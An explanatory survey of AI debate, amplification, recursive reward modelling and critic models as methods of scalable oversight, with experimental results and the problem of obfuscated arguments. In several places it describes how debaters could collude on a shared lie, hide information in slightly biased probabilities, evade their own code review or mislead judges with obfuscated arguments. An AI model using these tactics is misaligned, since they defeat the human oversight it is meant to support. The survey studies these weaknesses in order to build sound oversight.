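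The original halving trick fails if a process involves chance, as human judgement does, because Alice could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the outcome as a whole is wildly unlikely. In the 2023 protocol for this case, Alice states a probability for each step and Bob can challenge any of them. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual judgements change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the process, but it is large. With the constants given for this protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), settling one challenge would take about 20 million repeated judgements even if K were 1. Proofs like this seldom aim for small constants, so the figure is a poor guide to how many judgements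 a practical version would need. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees for sufficiently stable problems.

In the theorem, the designer can also choose a judge to suit the problem, but in a real debate the judge has to be a person. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know any of these terms may still be able to see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, with good reason. A debater might make an invalid step look logical, and a long debate may be hard to follow even when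 each step is easy. It is also difficult to combine evidence. Counts of primes add up, so a false total always leaves a false part for Bob to find, but considerations like the beaches and the passport can't be added up in this way.

People also tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Experiments can test whether they are still good enough judges. The main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), stated in its title, is somewhat encouraging.

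Even with a suitable judge, training may not find a winning strategy, even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters already know the judge's rules. In the paper's model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides. They get a new question each round, see only the verdict, and never find out the true answer.

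A few wrong verdicts can cause a learner to make many more mistakes in this setting. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where the best learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge is always right. If the judge can be wrong in k rounds, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels directly, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. These are worst cases, so they don't predict what would happen with a typical judge. But the original theorem assumes a judge who is always right, so it gives no reason to expect that a judge who is nearly always right would work nearly as well.

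### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels from the digit's strokes until the judge has seen four or six in total. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones. Hiding the image gives the debaters more information than the judge, which stands in for the advantage in reasoning they would have in the real case.

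The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had already trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. They kept it fixed during the debates because training it alongside the debaters would have required the true labels, and debate is supposed to work without them.

The experiment used two sets of rules. In one, the liar commits to a false digit at the start, and the judge decides which of the two claimed digits fits the pixels better. In the other, the liar doesn't commit to a digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong one.

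| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For the last column, each image went through nine games, one for every possible lie, and counted as a success only if the honest player won all nine. So the judge having two digits to choose from instead of ten doesn't by itself explain the higher results. Commitment helps because the honest player knows which lie to refute. If the liar claims that a 7 is a 1, the honest player can reveal the far end of the top bar. A liar who hasn't committed can switch to whichever digit fits the pixels, much like Alice switching to Hawaii.

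The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only pixels from the strokes, which prevented an honest player from disproving an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

A program chose each move by tree search, without any trained debaters. It played out 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge network to evaluate how each would end. Both players could therefore compute exactly how the judge would react to anything they showed it. The results are evidence that honesty is the better strategy in this game when both sides play very well. They can't show that training would produce such players, or that honesty would also be better when the arguments are in words. The experiment also has no consultancy condition, so it doesn't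 separate the effect of an opponent from the effect of having someone choose the pixels.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could talk and draw rectangles, but each could reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might say it is a blade of grass behind a dog. Alice can then reply that grass would also show green above or below the spot. If she states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal his one pixel to prove her wrong, he has more or less admitted she is right. In informal games the honest player usually won, but the paper reports no formal trial.

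The MNIST game inspired a more general model by Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. The world is a list of features, and each statement reveals the true value of one. The judge updates correctly on what it sees, but doesn't allow for the debaters having picked it. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater has turns, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal everything relevant alone. With one feature too many, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Three kinds of question cause trouble:

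- If the question is whether all of a set of pixels are dark, the honest side has to reveal every one of them, and the liar only has to avoid helping.
- If the question is whether the number of dark pixels is odd, the last pixel can always reverse the answer, so nothing the judge learns before then is of any use.
- A liar can also raise a problem that sounds serious and has a solution, which forces the honest side to spend a turn on the solution. Enough of these will use up the debate.

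The question about odd and even numbers is hard only because these debaters can't make general claims. If Alice could state the number of dark pixels in each half of the image, the debaters could settle the question by repeated halving, as they did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to debate's success.

"AI safety via debate" also proposes a test: if swapping who speaks first changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. The MNIST results fit this. In the six-pixel game without commitment, the honest player won 67.4% of the time when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second, a gap of about 14 points. With commitment, the gap was only three points. Developers could run this test on questions whose answers nobody knows, which makes it more useful than most ways of checking a debate. A small gap would not prove that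 the winner was right, though, since a judge with a firm false belief might reach the same wrong verdict whichever side spoke first.

### Why the opponent is a copy

A debate needs opponents of similar strength, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using two copies of the same model is the easiest way to match their strength. In the discussion with Irving and colleagues, Christiano doubted that using copies was a large advantage. A model can be better at arguing one side of a question than the other, so two copies may still be unequal once they have taken sides. Copies may also share a blind spot, in which case neither will expose the errors it causes.

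Training against a copy also raises the difficulty gradually. When training starts from scratch, both debaters play at random, and Alice only has to be a little better than random to win. As she improves, Bob has to improve to keep up, so neither faces an opponent far above its own level. Self-play worked for Go, but training is less certain to stabilize in debate, where models that have become honest might lose the ability to expose a lie.

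The third advantage is that copies can read each other's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it produces its output. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater the other's activations from earlier turns. If Alice is lying on purpose, Bob should be able to find some trace of it there. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, although Bob would still have to convince the judge. That seems optimistic, since it assumes that Bob can learn to interpret the activations, and nobody had tried it. They add that training should treat the shared activations as fixed, so that Alice can't learn to shape her own in ways that disrupt Bob's play.

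Sharing activations would also help when one debater has private information. The commenters discussed two suppliers competing for a contract, where one could make a false claim about its own factory and the other would have no way of knowing. Copies of a model start out with the same information, but Alice could run a long calculation before the debate and misreport the result. Bob might not have time to repeat the calculation, but he might not need to repeat it if he could see her activations.

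Even with identical weights, the two debaters have unequal roles if one speaks first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both speak at once, running each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap, like the 6.5 extra points the second player gets in Go.

### Why the debaters can't both win

Training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. To reduce this risk, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but they thought this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that could be used to assign the reward, so in practice the judge would be rewarding statements that seem honest and agree with each other. Two debaters could earn that reward by telling the same lie, and since they are copies, they might well arrive at the same lie without coordinating. Bob would also lose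 by exposing Alice's lie under a shared reward, whereas he gains by exposing it in the zero-sum game.

The debaters can still agree under the zero-sum rules, because both may open with the same answer. Irving said in the online discussion that if that answer is true, the rest of the game doesn't matter. He was more concerned about whether debaters might tend toward such ties, giving the same answer even when it was slightly wrong.

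Lechner and colleagues argue for cooperation between debaters on the grounds that it can help them learn. They construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters can learn after a constant number of mistakes. Their cooperating debaters raise objections in good faith, to find out as much as possible from each verdict. This doesn't really address the worry about collusion. The debaters' shared goal is to minimise the number of wrong answers, which nobody reveals to them in this model. That number would be a poor basis for a reward in practice, since computing it requires the labels that debate is meant to supply. The result does suggest that opposition has a drawback, and that some of what makes debate safer may also make it slower to learn from.

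Having an opponent also doesn't control everything a debater might do. Holland and colleagues argue that there are usually several honest ways to win, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. Alice could win against Bali by citing either the passport or the price of flights, and her choice affects what else the traveller comes to believe. In the protocol where Alice states probabilities, she can shade each one slightly without losing, because the judge rules against her only if the error is large enough. Each small bias can carry a little information about something unrelated to the question, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a bias that persists over many rounds. This leaves less room for the tactic but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript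 carries no hidden information.

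## Combining the two, with amplified debaters and assisted judges

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and their paper ends by comparing the two methods. The methods' components are similar enough that a designer can move some of them from one to the other.

### Matching the parts

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules, each with a counterpart in debate.

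| Module in amplification | Job | Counterpart in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Answers questions | Alice, who defends an answer |
| Questioner | Turns a question into subquestions | Bob, who picks what to dispute |
| Checker | Combines the replies into a final answer | The judge |

In the toy experiments on amplification, a single model, H', did the last two jobs. Irving and colleagues separate them because the methods differ most in the questioner. A questioner learns by imitating the subquestions that people ask, while Bob learns by trying to beat Alice.

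The theory also suggests that debate and amplification can settle the same questions, though this doesn't make them equally easy to train. The theorem about debate defines PSPACE through games with polynomially many moves. Equivalently, PSPACE is the set of problems that a procedure can solve by calling itself, as long as the chain of calls is only polynomially deep. Amplification has this form, since each copy can consult further copies. The tree of calls may be exponentially large, but a computer working through one branch at a time only has to remember the chain it is on.

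Debate has the advantage over amplification when there are many possible subquestions. To find the best of a thousand holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs a tree ten levels deep, while a debate needs only two statements because Bob does the searching. Debate works even if no person could have thought of the right question. It also helps with rare errors. If one lookup in a million is wrong, training on randomly chosen subquestions will almost never reach the error, but a debater who knows where it is can lead the judge to it in 20 halvings, as Bob did with the primes.

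Amplification gives feedback on every step, whereas debate gives feedback only on who won. The simplest form of amplification also needs only imitation, without reinforcement learning.

Irving and colleagues suggest that each method could borrow from the other. Developers could reward the questioner for questions that help the checker expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make the questioner something like Bob. They could also train debaters partly on statements written by people.

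Another variant would add step-by-step feedback to debate. A new pair of debaters would make each pair of statements, and the judge would pick a winner after each pair, so the seventh Alice would have no reason to defend a lie the second one told. But the judge would have to recognise a good statement in the middle of a debate, which can be much harder than judging the whole debate. For example, an amateur can count the score of a finished game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

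### Debaters made of a person and a model

In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger (2020) proposed a fuller combination, in which each debater is a person who can consult the model. He calls the model M and the team Amp(M). One round of training goes like this:

1. The developers draw a question Q.
2. Amp(M) reads the debate so far and gives the next argument, including the answer it favours.
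3. The developers add the argument to the record, along with a trace of how the team produced it, so that interpretability tools can inspect it.
4. Amp(M) decides whether the argument is a sufficient answer to Q. If not, the debate returns to step 2 and the other side speaks.
5. When the debate stops, Amp(M) decides whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered arguments were more helpful. This determines the winner.
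6. The developers train M on the result.

The team is therefore debater, timekeeper and judge. To save effort, a random rule decides which questions are worth a person's time.

In the holiday example, a person might ask copies of M about weather and prices before arguing for Alaska. Amp(M) finds this argument insufficient, so the other side, also a person with copies of M, argues for Bali. If the debate ends with Alaska ahead, M gets a positive reward for its part in the Alaska arguments and a negative reward for its part in the Bali arguments. M also answers the same questions alone, including "What is the next argument?", and training moves its answers towards those the person and copies produce together.

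M therefore learns from a reward for winning, as in debate, and from a supervised loss, as in amplification. A third term penalises behaviour that Amp(M) considers catastrophic. Leaving that out, a weighted sum of the other two would be

loss = w × d(M(q), Amp(M)(q)) − (1 − w) × r

Here q is a question that the team answered during the round, d measures how much two texts differ, and r is the reward. Training minimises the loss. The procedure is pure amplification when w is 1, because only imitation counts, and pure debate when w is 0, because only winning counts. Developers could change w gradually during training. Hubinger offers two alternatives to the weighted sum: maximising the reward while keeping the imitation error below a limit, or making the imitation error part of the reward.

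M needs the reward because it can't copy the team perfectly. M can't learn from imitation alone which of its errors matter, since a text can differ from the original by one word and mean the opposite. Errors that lose debates reduce M's reward. Competition may also produce arguments that no person would have thought of.

Changing the length of the debate is a second way to adjust the mixture. If Amp(M) always accepts the first argument, there is no opposing argument and M just learns to imitate the team. Longer debates bring the procedure closer to pure debate. Hubinger likes this because the procedure would use amplification where it gives good answers and switch to debate where it doesn't.

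But this relies on the team knowing when its answer is good. If the team is confident and wrong, the debate stops before anyone can object. Irving and colleagues avoid this by continuing the debate until one side resigns.

Commenters raised other problems. If M is weak, the team might never be satisfied, so the debate might never end. One also doubted that the reward would teach the two sides to oppose each other, because M might learn to give whichever answer convinces the judge on both odd and even turns. Hubinger called it "quite questionable" whether the trained model would have the aims that training rewards, and thought this would depend on the interpretability tools. The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiment.

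### A person who relays advice badly

Another commenter objected that the model now takes part in the game only through a person. The usual argument for debate concerns the equilibrium that self-play should reach, but the person's habits can change what M should say at that equilibrium.

The commenter's example was a model that advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but suppose this person dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock instead a third of the time. The model should then recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The person will follow two-thirds of the paper recommendations, so they will play paper 33% of the time, and the other third will raise rock from 17% to 33%. The model has learned to give skewed advice so that the person makes the right moves. In a debate, it might learn to exaggerate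 points that people tend to underrate.

The commenter also suggested a reply, which Hubinger accepted: the team is supposed to be more capable than M alone, so anyone trusted with the job shouldn't make M's moves worse. Hubinger said he mainly wanted the procedure to end up as amplification, so he was less worried about the debate equilibrium. He expected M and Amp(M) to become almost identical in most cases, which would restore that equilibrium.

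In the rock-paper-scissors example, though, M and the team can't become identical while the team plays well. The team plays paper less often than M recommends it, unless M never recommends it. If M starts with a third for each move and copies the team in every round, paper falls from 33% to 22%, then to 15%, and eventually to almost nothing. M is left with two-thirds rock and one-third scissors, and an opponent who always plays paper would win two games out of three. Repeated imitation has amplified the person's bias. Real people might notice that paper was disappearing, but a bias they are unaware of could build up in the same way.

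### Helping the judge with an earlier model

The judge can also get help when the debaters get none, or when there is no debate. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers train a first agent, A₁, from ordinary human feedback. A₁ helps the person evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, which then helps evaluate A₃'s, and so on. Leike and colleagues describe this as iterated amplification with a learned reward in place of imitation. The agents can share weights, or be copies of one agent playing against each other.

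One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read a whole novel for every reward, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and a person could check the assistants' work while training them.

The list of jobs has to be complete, because the writing agent isn't rewarded for anything the evaluation leaves out. If nobody checks whether the ending makes sense, the ending can get worse without lowering the agent's reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent cause larger mistakes in the next. As the chain gets longer, the person does a smaller share of the work and has to trust the assistants with the rest.

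Leike and colleagues describe what the method could achieve with the same kind of formula as the debate paper. A₂ proposes some work x, A₁ responds with assistance y, and the person's verdict is φ(x, y). The formula is ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which is one step above NP. The "for every y" fits an assistant that searches for faults in x, and in this analogy that search adds to what the judge can settle. An assistant that only searched for reasons to accept x would give ∃x ∃y φ(x, y), which is still in NP because one agent could supply both x and y.

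### What labellers caught with a model's critique

Jan Leike later worked on two OpenAI studies of assistants that do only this. In the first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Because the same model did both jobs, any information the writer has about its mistakes should also be available to the critic. One summary described a text about a king as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

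Labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either without help or after seeing eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including some in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The first two rows below cover the model's summaries, and the rest cover the deliberately misleading ones.

| Result | Without the model's critiques | With them |
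|---|---|---|
| Summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labellers didn't take much longer with help. Most of the extra criticisms were minor and many concerned omissions, though labellers also found more serious errors. The share of invalid criticisms barely changed, but labellers made more criticisms, so invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

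Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to name a flaw was catching up with their ability to tell that a summary had one. A copy in a debate may therefore detect that an answer is bad without being able to tell the judge what is wrong with it.

The second study moved to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to write critiques, starting from the same network as the study's ChatGPT models. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers had a known flaw to check each critique against. The contractors then ranked critiques, and the researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

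In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder called `/safedir2` would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this bug, though it exaggerated the seriousness of some other problems in the same code.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, even though they spent about 50 minutes on each review. The contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the library involved, like a reviewer of Bun who didn't know that a pipe closes late. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

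CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems, though still more than reviews people wrote alone. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

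They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the rating. Second labellers who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the reviewers had read its argument.

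Critics did much worse in a test closer to ordinary preference labelling. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one correct and one wrong, without running the code. Giving them a critique of each solution didn't help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic needed more computation, since finding a correct solution took many attempts and the critic had only one attempt at each critique. Saunders and colleagues had also tried a comparison task first and found it harder to work with. Spotting more flaws doesn't necessarily help a labeller choose the better answer, and RLHF often depends on that choice.

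Neither study trained a new model on the improved labels to see whether it behaved better. McAleese and colleagues note that a critic may remove some human biases and add consistent ones of its own, which could make training worse.

### Reviewers and critiques of critiques since 2025

OpenAI has since put a reviewer into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a version of the coding model Codex that can read a whole project and run its code, where CriticGPT saw only a short answer. By October 2025 it was handling over 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It tries to avoid false alarms, even at the cost of missing some bugs, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. The value of a comment is

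P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty, a comment is worth showing when it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. In training, OpenAI uses separate automated checks that allow more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes. Kenton and colleagues use their critic, which learns by self-play, only during training.

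The same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. Authors changed their code after 46% of the comments on changes Codex had written, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the model hasn't learned to evade its own review, but say they have no clean way to measure whether it has. A bug that both copies overlook produces no comment, so it wouldn't affect either percentage. They also warn that teams may start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

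If a critique is too hard to judge, a second critique can assess the first. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each level. At the first level, a person reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, criticises them and picks an answer. At the next, another person does the same after also reading two of these critiques, and so on. The table shows how often people picked the right answer.

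| Material judged | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's work, mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model's work, harder mathematics | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| A 7-billion-parameter model's work, harder English | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Part of the improvement in the first row comes from using more people. A critique of critiques takes about as much work as five answers, and a majority vote among five answers already scored 81.8%. On civil service exam questions, the same vote scored 83.6%, compared with 85.9% for critiques of critiques. When people judged a model's work, most of the gain came from the first critique, and the third level lowered accuracy. If these tests had 64 questions, like those in the first experiment, the rise from 68.8% to 70.3% is one more correct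 answer. Models that took the human role had notable weaknesses in criticising critiques.

Help from a model can also fail to improve a person's judgement. In one study in *Confirmation bias*, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also got GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who know the system is usually right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) finds in a feasibility study that a detailed critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which problems the human supervisor pays attention to. The label a supervisor gives after reading a critique therefore depends partly on what the critique mentions.

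Leike and colleagues' other example in 2018 was an agent that writes research papers, with an assistant to check that the experiments were sound. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested current models on a simple version of the assistant's job. Each model compared two research proposals that were identical except that one had a serious flaw. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their choices. They also favoured specific detail and conventional methods, even when these contained the flaw. Real proposals can have several flaws and come without a sound version for comparison, so *Tampered ML* describes its accuracy figures as optimistic.

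## Obfuscated arguments and the protocols designed to survive them

Saunders and colleagues found that a model may detect a bad answer without being able to name the flaw. A debater in that position can lose to a dishonest opponent, and a team at OpenAI had already seen this happen to human debaters.

### Physics questions with an expert liar

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials from the second half of 2019 in which people played the debaters. Two people who understood a physics question argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by any means that might work. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

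The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, if one ignores the weight of the air.)

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and the judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. They could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true, which left the honest debater attacking the breakdown instead of explaining the right answer.

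The team changed the rules to counter each tactic as it appeared. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes further changes made by December 2020.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state a few short claims and object to each other's. The next round covers only one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
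| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing the meaning of a word partway through | A debater can question a saved copy of the opponent |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next claim costs a debater part of its score |
| Overstating a probability | Debaters earn a score for accuracy instead of a win or a loss |

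The last rule is needed because a judge who only picks winners rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the liar says 99.99%. In 98 of 100 such cases, the claim is true and the liar looks more accurate than an honest debater. With a logarithmic score, the liar scores about 0.02 more than the honest debater in each of those cases but about 5.3 less in each of the other two, so honesty scores higher on average.

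### Questioning a copy that can't see the rest of the debate

Shifting meanings were harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a tub, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The liar used whichever meaning protected the step under attack, and the honest debater had too few characters to explain the switch.

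Cross-examination deals with this by saving a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and show the judge the answer. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to what was said afterward.

Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four, and she counted 5 twice. Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the two ranges overlap and he can dispute the addition. If it doesn't, he can dispute the second count, because 7 is the only prime left. He can ask the question about ten times, and if the answers differ, he can show the judge the contradiction.

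Developers can limit a copy of a language model to the earlier rounds of a debate just by deleting the later messages from its prompt. The human debaters instead relied on good faith, going back and replaying the debate when an answer surprised the opponent. Barnes and colleagues also considered questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds, but hadn't tested it.

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. It may also make training less stable. To stay vague, a debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but give the same answers as its own copies, even though all of them are the same model. The team suspected that this game has no equilibrium.

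### One false step in a hundred

None of these rules helps if the honest debater can't find the flaw. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

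Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, her conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. Bob can only guess, so he names the false step 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins.

The judge does no better by choosing steps at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out for a similar case that one random check among J items guarantees only a 1/J chance of finding a flaw. The judge would need to check 50 of Alice's steps for an even chance of finding the false one and 95 for a 95% chance, which is hardly less work than reading everything.

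The judge also can't conclude much from what Bob says. An honest Alice might give 100 true steps, and a dishonest Bob might claim that one of them must be false but that he can't tell which. This debate looks almost identical to one in which Bob is honest and Alice's argument is obfuscated. A judge who believes Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, while a judge who believes Bob will reject long honest ones.

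Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement whose truth nobody knows, and exactly one piece will still be false. After seven rounds she has 128 pieces, each with a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one. Bob has to choose a half in every round and can do no better than guess at random.

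The liar looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. After repeating this many times, the liar has either a true claim to defend or a collection of false assumptions that together support the answer.

Barnes and Christiano also use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. An honest debater can prove with a standard test that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which claim is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing for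 primes is much easier than factoring.

The researchers were more worried about the physics questions. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they had been studying, and they saw no obvious way to distinguish these from honest arguments. The honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument tree expanded, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the honest side.

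These trials show that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but not how often debaters would use them or how well they would work. Neither report gives overall accuracy figures. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, the answer was "Not systematically". The tactic's value was less clear in free-text debates because liars had so many other options.

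### Why this undermines the 2018 argument

Bob could always find the false step if he had the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a real model's learned concepts would give it shortcuts to the right part of an enormous argument. The trials made this seem too optimistic. An expert may know from experience that a conclusion is wrong, but that experience doesn't necessarily help them find the false step in an argument built from entirely different concepts.

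The halving game with primes has the same weakness if Bob can only estimate the counts. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only in ranges of about a thousand, and Alice's total for a range of about a million is 32 too high. She spreads the surplus as evenly as she can. Bob has to choose a half ten times before the range is small enough to count, and each choice discards about half of the remaining errors. If Alice's estimates are good, roughly 32 of the 1,024 small ranges contain an error, so Bob ends up in one of them about 3% of the time.

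Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can only be trusted on problems in MA. These are roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and easy enough for a fast checker to verify, possibly using randomness. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Debate could therefore settle questions too big for the judge, but only if the full argument is small enough for the debaters to work through.

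The same problem affects iterated amplification, where an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question that leads to subquestions the copies can't answer. According to one reply to *Debate update*, it isn't always possible to tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

A judge can test a long argument by checking a few steps at random if the argument fails only when many steps are false. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails only when at least 30 are false. If it does fail, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find a false one about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this robust or by arguments short enough to check in full.

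### Writing out every step

A commenter on *Debate update* suggested having each debater write out a complete argument at the start, so that the opponent can quote any unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works if the argument is short enough to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a similar idea into a theorem in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate. The name means that both the honest debater and the judge have to be efficient. If every human judgement has a fixed answer, the protocol is:

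1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it relies on.
3. The judge reads only those steps and decides whether the one Bob named follows. If it does, Alice wins.

For a question that takes T steps to answer, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays fixed.

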